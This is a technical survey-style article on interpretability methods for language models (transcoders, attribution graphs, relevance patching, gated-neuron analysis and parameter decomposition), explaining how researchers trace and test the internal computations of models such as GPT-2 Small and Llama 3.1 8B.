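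The 6-plus-9 feature also responds outside written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it is active just before the model predicts the year 1995. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the model has to add the same last digits, 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changes the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in addition in general and doesn't just respond to the prompt's format.

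### Connections that never matter

The connection weights should also show how the features work together on other sums. Ameisen and colleagues analyzed only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and found that most of the connections made sense.

For the full set of features this worked badly. Millions of features share the same residual stream, and many have large connection weights although they are never active on the same text. An input-independent weight shows what would happen if the earlier feature were active, which is of little use if this never happens when the later one could respond. To remove such connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight V_ij by

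E[a_i·a_j] / E[a_j]

where E is the average over many tokens. The factor is zero if the two features are never active together. This made the connections of one example feature, which promotes the names of games, much easier to read. But it also hides inhibition. If feature i always keeps feature j inactive, the product a_i·a_j is always zero, and a connection that matters a great deal disappears from the list.

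### Greater-than again

The year comparison in GPT-2 Small is a useful test for transcoders because Hanna and colleagues had already examined the neurons involved. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP layer 10 with a transcoder and ranked its features by how much their activation varied over all 100 start years. The top features respond to start years in certain ranges and raise the scores of the years after them. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that with neurons took many more. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the scores of all years almost equally. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer.

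In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small. The transcoder has 49,152 features per layer, an average of 79 active features, and 59% token accuracy. The researchers made an attribution graph for a war that began in 1711, picked the most influential features, and measured how each affects the scores for about 100 start years.

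The features are clearly relevant. Many are active just before the larger number in a sequence, and some unexpectedly respond to whether a number is odd or even. However, the most influential feature for the answer 18 hardly depends on the start year. It raises years after 12, which is right for 1711, but it also wrongly raises 62 when the war began in 1790. Another feature is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and raises years from 10 to about 30.

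Goodfire contrasts this with the neurons in the original study, whose effects depend more clearly on the start year. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the features. A graph for 1711 favours features that help with 1711, including a general preference for late years, and it can't show features that are active only for later start years. Dunefsky and colleagues chose features whose activation changes with the start year, so they were bound to find features that depend on it. The original neurons also include one that raises late years regardless of the start year. To tell how much of the comparison the cross-layer transcoder missed, researchers would need to select features over all start years.

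### Can one trust the replacement?

A transcoder explains only the part of the layer it reproduces. Error nodes represent the rest, so a researcher can see how much of an answer depends on what the transcoder missed. In one case from Ameisen and colleagues, someone asks Haiku for malicious code in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognized the request.

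Training a larger transcoder reduces the error, but it also tends to split features into more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The larger the transcoder, the fewer prompts each feature covered. They group related features by hand to restore the general category, but this takes a lot of work and depends on the researcher's judgment.

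Even an accurate transcoder might produce the same outputs as the model through different steps. Cross-layer features make this more likely because they skip steps that the model may take. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn, which the cross-layer version hides.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by changing activations and comparing the effects. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of an ablation in the real model. When they made the same changes in the real model and the corrected replacement, the directions of the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The agreement got much worse over subsequent layers. So the graphs are reasonable guides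 to short chains of cause and effect, but longer chains need their own experiments, like those for 36 + 59.

### The same output from a different formula

Even a transcoder that matched an MLP layer's output on every input would not describe the layer's original neurons, because two formulas can always agree and still compute their output by completely different steps. For example, a pair of GELU neurons can pass its input on unchanged, and so can a matrix. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 GELU neurons, while Goodfire's replacement has sixteen times as many ReLU features.

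Replacing a layer with a transcoder could obscure how three GELU neurons multiply two small numbers. A sum of ReLU features consists of flat pieces, so it can only approximate the curved surface x·y, and a closer match takes more features. These features could be thresholds on x, on y and on x + y. A researcher could label all of them correctly without learning that the original layer gets the product from the curvature of GELU.

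The lookup features may be an example of this. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" summarizes what many neurons do together, but it does not show how they do it. The model might use something like a lookup table, or it might represent digits as positions on a circle and rotate them, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's work suggests. A transcoder would have to split either computation into separate features, because each feature can only add a fixed vector.

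### Replacing the features with small matrices

Members of the same team at Anthropic made a similar criticism. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, write that transcoders "shatter" a computation into tiny pieces, and that lookup features miss important structure in how models represent numbers. They propose to replace the MLP layer with

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t) · (U_t·V_t·x)

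The first factor is a gate that determines when transform t is active. The second is a low-rank matrix, U_t·V_t, applied to the input. The vector that an active transform adds therefore depends on the input, whereas a transcoder feature always adds the same vector.

Adding last digits illustrates why this could be more efficient. If the digit 6 is a point six tenths of the way around a circle, adding 9 rotates it another nine tenths of a turn, to 5. A single transform that is active when the second number ends in 9 could do this for any last digit of the first number. Ten such transforms would cover every pair of last digits, whereas a complete lookup table needs 100 entries. This example is hypothetical, as Lindsey and colleagues have not shown that their method finds such rotations in Haiku.

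In the middle layer of Haiku, the smallest mixtures reproduced the MLP's output better than transcoders that had the same number of active parts and were trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures also matched the real layer's response to small input changes better than the transcoders did. A transcoder is at a disadvantage here because, with 80 active features, small changes in its input can change its output in at most 80 independent directions.

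But counting active parts makes the mixtures look simpler than they are. A transform of rank r contains about as many numbers as r transcoder features, and the ranks in Haiku ranged from 32 to 512, so there can be as much to explain in one active transform as in 512 active features. The gates are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features (one is active on Spanish text), but the matrices are harder. Some transforms also look redundant. In one graph, a "France" transform connects a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues call the work preliminary and don't claim that their method is strictly better than transcoders.

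Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. They argue that allowing only a few neurons to be active at once, as transcoders do, raises a model's loss too much. Their Mixture of Decoders instead divides the layer into tens of thousands of sublayers and activates a few of them. The sublayers' weight matrices have full rank but share most of their parameters, which keeps the total size manageable. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, they report that the method balances sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders do, and that its features are similarly specialized.

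### Features that meet in the same neuron

Another response is to keep the model's neurons and measure how strongly features mix inside them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this with a crosscoder, a dictionary that describes several layers at once with a single set of features. If feature j has activation u_j and direction d_j at the input of an MLP layer, it contributes u_j·(w_k·d_j) to the pre-activation of neuron k. The feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, is the dominant feature of that neuron on that token. Apart from a scaling factor, the interaction between it and another feature j is

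‖v_k‖ · |u_j·(w_k·d_j)|

where ‖v_k‖ is the length of the neuron's output weights. For a ReLU neuron, this is the largest error that can result from leaving out feature j. The formula comes from an attempt to prove how well a model performs from an explanation of its parts, as Yip and colleagues did for modular addition. For a complete language model, the errors are still too large for such a proof to guarantee anything useful.

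The researchers applied the metric to a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. On average, the dominant feature in a standard crosscoder accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. A typical neuron therefore applies its nonlinear function to a mixture of features, and describing it by its strongest feature leaves out most of its input.

Some of this mixing comes from the crosscoder, not the model. When the researchers penalized interactions during the crosscoder's training, the dominant feature's share rose to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% higher reconstruction error. The model's weights did not change, so the standard crosscoder had divided the activations into features that overlap more than necessary.

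In the middle layer, they then kept only each neuron's dominant feature on each token. With a standard crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovers, compared with 63% for a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty. With a stronger penalty, even the full set of features recovered only about half as much performance as in the standard crosscoder.

The metric also counts features whose effects add up linearly. If two features contribute 3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, its activation is 5, the sum of the activations they would produce separately. If they contribute 3 and −2, its activation is 1, while the separate activations would be 3 and 0. The metric has the same value in both cases, although only the second involves the nonlinearity. It therefore gives an upper limit on how much a neuron combines features nonlinearly, and the true amount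 could be much smaller.

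## Tracing single gated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 200 of the 458,752 gated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (14,336 in each of 32 layers) were enough to reproduce how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. Doing the same with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes about as many units, even though researchers build SAEs and transcoders because they expect single neurons to mix too many features to be useful. The paper's method treats part of each neuron's nonlinear function as a constant, so it shows which neurons mattered for an answer but not why they became active.

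### "Have" or "has"?

The test sentences stop just before a verb. After "The secretaries near the cars" the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should do the reverse. Other sentences put a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb next. Arora and colleagues scored the model by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

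A circuit in this test is simply a set of neurons. To evaluate it, the researchers fix all other neurons at their average activations, leave the attention layers running, and measure the score again. Let m(M) be the score of the intact model, m(∅) the score with every neuron fixed, and m(C) the score when only the circuit's neurons work normally. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

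Completeness is the same fraction, measured with the circuit's neurons fixed and all the others working normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. A circuit that scores 4.6 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the rest of the model scores 1.2 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

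The second measure is meant to detect backup mechanisms. If two separate groups of neurons can each make the verb agree, either group looks perfect by the first measure, but ablating one does little damage because the other can still make the verb agree.

### Two changes that made the circuit smaller

Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features usually treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the neurons, although each coordinate is a weighted sum over all 14,336 hidden units. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the output matrix, which have a privileged basis, and needed about 100 times fewer units to reach the same faithfulness and completeness.

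This brought neurons close to SAE features, and the remaining gap came from how researchers chose the neurons. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one takes too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. The usual estimate, integrated gradients, moves the neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the other sentence of the pair to its value on the real one and averages the slope of the score along the way. Arora and colleagues took ten steps, each requiring a backward pass through the model.

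They replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats the same neuron at two different words as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Activations also had an advantage over MLP outputs in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Neurons matched one family of SAEs on one grammatical task. The sentences follow fixed templates. The ablations also leave attention intact, so the 200 neurons don't have to move information about the subject to the position of the verb. A full circuit is much larger than a list of neurons because it includes their connections. Reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons.

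Agreement circuits seem to have a stable core. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies RelP to checkpoints of the Pythia models, looking only at the subject of the sentence. In Pythia 1B, 42 neurons met a fixed threshold at step 8,000 and 21 met it at step 18,000. All 21 were among the original 42, and 18 of them still met the threshold at the end of training. The paper concludes that the circuit becomes sparser, although the number of neurons meeting the threshold had risen back to 41 by step 50,000.

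### What RelP does with the nonlinearity

A gated neuron in Llama computes

h = SiLU(g) · u = g · σ(g) · u

where g and u are its two projections of the input, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and SiLU is another name for Swish. RelP runs the model normally, then freezes σ(g) at the value it had on that input. With s for the frozen value, the neuron becomes s·g·u. RelP also freezes the attention patterns and the normalization factors.

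The formula still contains the product of g and u. Multiplying either one by its slope therefore gives s·g·u, which is the whole activation h, and the two shares add up to 2h. RelP corrects this by halving each share. If g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 5.28, and g and u receive 2.64 each. These shares can then be divided among the earlier neurons that contributed to g and u, without losing any of the activation or counting it twice.

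Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *RelP* at the same time as Arora and colleagues, who adopted the name. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked its estimates against activation patching, which actually replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. They used sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by patching was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP.

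A gated neuron shows one reason to distrust the ordinary gradient. SiLU reaches its minimum near g = −1.28, where its slope is zero, so the gradient there assigns zero credit to anything that feeds the gate, even though the neuron is contributing to the output.

But freezing σ has a drawback. Suppose a gated neuron has the same gate pre-activation as the AND neuron from the first section, g = 4(a + b) − 6, and u is 1 on every input. When an input has both properties, g = 2 and σ(g) = 0.881.

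| a | b | g | Real activation | Activation with σ frozen at 0.881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −0.01 | −5.28 |

In the table, the two versions agree only on the input for which σ was frozen. The frozen neuron is a sum of a, b and a constant. RelP would give a and b equal positive credit, just as it would for a neuron that really computed this sum. So the scores correctly show which earlier neurons pushed the gate up, but not that the gate opens only when both properties are present.

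This does not undermine the agreement result, because Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons and ran the final ablations on the original model with all its nonlinear functions. But it does limit what one can conclude from a diagram of the connections. To learn why a gate opened, a researcher has to vary the input, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they plotted arithmetic neurons over all pairs of numbers.

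*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) partly does this by comparing many inputs. It splits a neuron's pre-activation into contributions from earlier components, each an activation times a fixed connection weight, as with transcoder features. The paper ranks components by how much their contributions vary across inputs, and finds that most connection weights are close to zero. If only a few components make the pre-activation vary, one could check how they combine to raise it above the threshold.

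### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't name the intermediate step, Texas. Using cross-layer transcoders, researchers at Anthropic had already found features for the intermediate step in this kind of question. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's own neurons show it too.

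For each of 50 such questions, the researchers used RelP to score every neuron by its contribution to the five highest logits, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. They left out 12 neurons that turned up on every task and at many positions. For Dallas, 257 neurons remained. They picked 23 of these by hand for their meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to or promote |
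|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts where the name of a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | one promotes words ending in "un" |

To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Every group except "state" changed the top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' labels.

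A single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, also had a large effect. Its description mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Scaling it between zero and twice its normal activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. So the model had the state's name available, and this neuron helped it get from the state to its capital.

This is good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step, but weaker evidence that neurons are readable in general, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons for being readable and chose a steering factor separately for each group. The circuit also leaves out the lookup itself. It contains neurons for Texas and neurons that promote "Austin", but none of the 23 has a description that connects the two. The model has to store that connection somewhere, perhaps in the same distributed way that Pythia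 2.8B stores which sport an athlete plays.

### How good are the descriptions?

People can't read the texts for all 458,752 neurons, so language models write the descriptions. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. To test a description, a model is given only that description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of a text. The description is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations.

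Choi and colleagues at Transluce (2024) applied this to Llama 3.1 8B. As Arora and colleagues explain, the system generates 20 candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best helps a specially trained model predict the activations. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so each neuron gets one description for each sign.

Those descriptions often sound unrelated to agreement, even for neurons that matter a great deal for it. Arora and colleagues read the activating texts themselves for some important neurons. Two of the neurons below had the highest scores at the subject noun in sentences like the one about the secretaries:

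| Neuron | Sign | Automatic description | What the researchers saw in the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12056, layer 19 | + | the token "podem" | plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese |
| 12056, layer 19 | − | direct references to objects or concepts | plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
| 4140, layer 17 | + | words indicating qualities or categories | plural nouns in several languages |

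"Podem" is Portuguese for "they can", so the first description is accurate about the word, but it misses the grammar. A model that used it to predict activations would do well on texts with "podem" and could get a decent score. The second description is so broad that it would fit most nouns.

The human readings look better, but the people who made them knew that the neurons came from an agreement circuit. Readers easily find themes in a list of top examples, as the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues showed. A test with readers who don't know the task would show how much of the improvement comes from the texts.

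### Two signs make four cases

A neuron's activation is positive when both projections are positive, but also when both are negative, since SiLU of a negative number is slightly negative. Separating activations only by sign can therefore mix two different cases. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that lists examples for each of the four sign combinations. They ran the open model OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts and recorded every neuron's projections.

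Their main example is neuron 9634 in the model's last layer. Its output weights point in the direction that raises the score of "again". Both sets of input weights point roughly the opposite way, so both projections tend to be negative when "again" is already a likely next word. The table shows the patterns that Gerstner and Schütze report, but its activations are made-up illustrations with a gate of ±1 and an input projection of ±3.

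| Gate | Input | Activation | Effect on "again" | Pattern in the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 2.19 | raises it | none obvious |
| + | − | −2.19 | lowers it | next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| − | + | −0.81 | lowers it | none obvious |
| − | − | 0.81 | raises it | "again" is often the next word, as in "once again" |

The last row is the easiest to interpret, but a conventional tool, the list of the neuron's highest activations, would not show it. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so when the gate is negative, the activation can be at most 0.28 times the size of the input projection. There is no such limit when the gate is positive. The list therefore contains only cases from the first row, such as the word "door" before "often", where no pattern is visible.

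The exact shape of the nonlinearity also matters here. With a ReLU gate, the activation in the last two rows would be zero, and the neuron could not boost "again" in "once again". The examples alone don't show whether the model depends on this small boost.

A single label for a Llama neuron may therefore cover two different situations. The label for neuron 8079, which steers the model towards capitals, describes its negative activations. These can come from an open gate and a negative input projection, or from a slightly negative gate and a positive projection, and the steering experiment doesn't distinguish them.

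### Neurons that strengthen or weaken what they detect

The "again" neuron writes in nearly the direction opposite to the one its input weights detect. An earlier paper looks for such relationships systematically. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compare a neuron's three weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They count a similarity as clearly different from zero if it is beyond ±0.5. This gives six classes:

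| Input weights compared with output weights | Gate weights parallel or opposite to output weights | Gate weights unrelated to output weights |
|---|---|---|
| similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| opposite | depletion | conditional depletion |
| unrelated | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction it detects in the residual stream, and a depletion neuron weakens it. In the conditional versions, whether this happens depends on a separate signal detected by the gate. For example, the input weights might detect "review" as a likely next word, the output weights might point the opposite way, and the gate might respond when a verb is likely to come next. If the input projection is 3 and the gate's is 2, the neuron subtracts 5.28 from the "review" direction. If the gate's projection is −1 instead, the neuron slightly strengthens that direction,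 adding 0.81.

In all 12 models examined, including Llama 3.1 8B, the median similarity between input and output weights is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end, so strengthening is more typical early on and weakening later. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a similarity of about ±0.016, so chance does not explain the many neurons beyond ±0.5.

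Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early neurons enrich the representation of a person or thing as a first step in recalling facts about it, and that late neurons sharpen the final prediction by removing candidates. This fits the baseball neuron in layer 5 of Pythia 2.8B, which amplified an existing signal. It also supports the suspicion of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues that some neurons delete information. But because the classification uses only the weights, it shows what a neuron would do to a direction, not how often that direction is present or how much the model's answer depends on the change.

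Many neurons also have gate and input weights that are almost perpendicular yet seem to stand for the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. The product of the two projections acts like an AND, so the neuron is strongly active only if two separate pieces of evidence for the concept are present.

### Groups of neurons in ordinary text

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from ten million pieces of ordinary text rather than from tasks picked by researchers, such as agreement and state capitals. They estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B mattered most for the next word in each piece, linked neurons that were often important together, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network of links into groups, which they call communities.

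One group of six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14, makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The researchers tested the group on 8,000 texts ending in "an" and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Set the six neurons to zero | 4.99 |
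| Set all neurons to zero except four that are almost always important | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six and those four | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these six layers thus accounted for nearly all of the layers' effect. Three of the four exceptions are also among the neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded for appearing everywhere.

The six neurons are partly interchangeable. On 100 texts, again with the rest of the six layers removed, taking out any one of them left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, while taking out a particular set of three raised it to 2.20. Keeping only the strongest neuron gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed, yet the other five could replace it completely. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

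It is unclear how much the neurons' nonlinear functions contribute here. The trigger is a single word, so a matrix might be enough, as with GPT-2's start years. Shilov and colleagues think some of their groups carry out successive steps, while others repeatedly add the same direction to the residual stream.

They found thousands of groups of up to 128 neurons each and tested them on another ten million texts. For 10.3% of the texts, some group accounted for what at least one MLP layer contributes to the prediction, compared with 3% for random groups in the same setup. For 3.3% of the texts, one group accounted for the contributions of at least twelve layers. A language model sorted the groups found at one setting by function, classifying 42% as completing common phrases and fewer than 4% as involved in retrieval or calculation.

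The 10.3% figure is not an upper limit, because the method covers only the last position in each text and may have missed some groups. But some computations seem to be spread across many neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines the neurons in GPT-2 that write to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the text. Ablating the 100 neurons most strongly connected to these heads removed less than 1% of the heads' benefit. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. According to the paper, induction heads depend more on other attention heads than on neurons.

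### Are neurons enough?

Arora and colleagues conclude that researchers should find out how far they can get with neurons before they train dictionaries, which take compute to train and never reproduce the model exactly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports this recommendation by reporting that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which could be studied directly as neurons. For features that match a neuron, the neuron's activation predicts when the feature is active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977.

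Nick Cammarata argues in an essay for Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), that many neurons that look polysemantic respond to related patterns because of how the network developed during training. For example, a neuron in an image model might first learn to detect meadows and later help to represent dogs, tennis balls and flowers, because these often appear in meadows.

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, doubts that neurons will be enough to understand language models. He accepts that many neurons have clearer meanings than people thought, and that better descriptions can reveal them. But he expects models to carry out more separate computations, including the recall of facts, than they have neurons, which would be impossible if each neuron had only one meaning. He also worries that a neuron's strongest activations give a plausible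 but incomplete picture of what it does. Some of Cammarata's evidence against superposition, he adds, comes from layers retrained with as few as ten neurons, where one wouldn't expect superposition to work.

The worry about strong activations also applies to newer descriptions. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues (2026) on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, in which short descriptions predict when neurons are strongly active. Such descriptions can miss what a neuron does at weak activations, which is where the "again" neuron's behaviour is clearest. Cammarata argues that weak activations matter less, and Heimersheim is waiting for the technical report before forming a view.

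The agreement circuit doesn't show whether each neuron has one meaning or several. If every behaviour needed 200 neurons of its own, Llama 3.1 8B would have room for fewer than 2,300 behaviours, so neurons must take part in many. Each neuron could still have one meaning, because a neuron for plural nouns is useful in many kinds of sentences. Facts are harder to explain this way, because there are many more of them than grammatical categories.

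## Splitting the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into simple parts

A transcoder replaces the original layer with a different one, while an analysis of single neurons keeps the layer but has to take the neurons as they are. A third approach splits the model's own weights into simpler pieces that add up to the original weights. Researchers at Goodfire and their collaborators did this for a small language model. Of about 10,000 pieces in use, around 200 per token are enough to roughly reproduce the model's predictions. But the pieces still share the same GELU neurons, and the researchers have only a first, crude measurement of how they interact there.

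### Pieces of rank one

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c·V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. For an input x, it computes a single number, V_c·x, and outputs that number times the vector U_c. It therefore reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. Δ is what remains of the weight matrix after subtracting all the subcomponents.

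There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. One is to split it by neuron, since each row of W_in is a rank-one piece that reads one direction and writes to one neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues let a piece write to many neurons. They also allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, to account for superposition.

The chosen split must be one where the model needs only a few pieces on any input and the others can be removed in any combination. The rule covers every combination because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all supposedly unnecessary pieces together would wrongly count both as unnecessary. Removing just one shifts the score by 3, so under the stricter rule the model needs both.

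The rule also excludes a trivial split that has a separate piece for every text in the training data. Each piece would produce the right output for its own text, and all the others would be declared unnecessary there. This would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining anything about it. The split fails under the rule because the output is spoiled when some of the other texts' pieces stay switched on.

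### The five loss terms

A second network, the causal importance function, receives the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 at each token position. At g = 1 the subcomponent has to stay, and at g = 0 it should be removable, wholly or partly. The training procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r_c is. If g_c is 0, the mask equals r_c. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0.

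Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function together to minimize a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, D is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's, N is the number of token positions in a batch, and S_c is the sum of g_c^p over these positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings S_c closer to a count of the positions where g_c is above zero.

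| Term | Formula | Weight | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | D for random r | 0.5 | good predictions after random removals |
| Adversarial reconstruction | D for the most damaging r | 0.5 | good predictions after the worst removals |
| Importance minimality | (1/N)·Σ_c S_c | 0.0002 | few important subcomponents per token |
| Frequency minimality | (1/N)·Σ_c S_c·log₂(1 + S_c) | 0.0001 | one job per subcomponent |
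| Remainder | mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 | subcomponents that add up to W |

The fourth term discourages one rank-one piece from serving two unrelated circuits. Suppose each circuit is needed at 500 positions, and never both at once. A single piece that serves both is important at 1,000 positions. If it is split in two, each half is important at 500, so the third term doesn't change, but the fourth term, before division by N, falls from 9,967 to 8,969.

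An optimizer searches for the most damaging r by gradient ascent. This adversary is the main difference from two earlier methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which needed too much compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a more scalable method that tests random removals. Random removals were too weak a test for language models. Without the adversarial term in training, an adversary could find removals that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

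But an unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. If a model runs many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones each add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each contribute either 0.01 or −0.01. Their total is typically about 0.3 in size, but an adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves a total of about 5. So when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same r for every text in a batch, which prevents it from tuning r to the noise in one text.

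### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

The model has four layers, with 3,072 GELU neurons in each MLP layer. About 28 million of its 67 million parameters are outside the embedding. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They made 38,912 subcomponents available, and 9,972 were still in use after the decomposition was trained. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token position.

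| Version of the model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Less important subcomponents partly removed at random | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 raises perplexity by about 26%. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the 205 pieces miss much of what it learned later.

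The result against an adversary depends on how long the adversary searches. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization and 25.3 after 160. Giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of only about 8. So not every combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces can be safely removed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that much more robust decompositions are possible.

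The importance function is also far bigger than the model, since its stated dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters. Although the pieces are simple, nobody has interpreted the network that determines which of them matter on a given text.

### Compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, their decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whether they counted the parts per matrix, per layer or by the number of parameters. But they trained the decomposition to preserve the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output.

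They therefore also trained transcoders on the final predictions. In this training, a replacement layer can receive either the original residual stream or one that already contains the errors of earlier replacements. The table shows how much the average loss rises with per-layer transcoders and with the decomposition.

| Method | Tested on the original stream | Tested on the stream with errors |
|---|---|---|
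| Transcoders trained on the original stream | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the stream with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat the decomposition under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others. If a transcoder accurately reproduced its MLP layer, its performance would depend less on where its input came from. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors.

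In a blind test of readability, a language model had to pick out the one text that did not activate a given subcomponent or transcoder feature. It did about as well with subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

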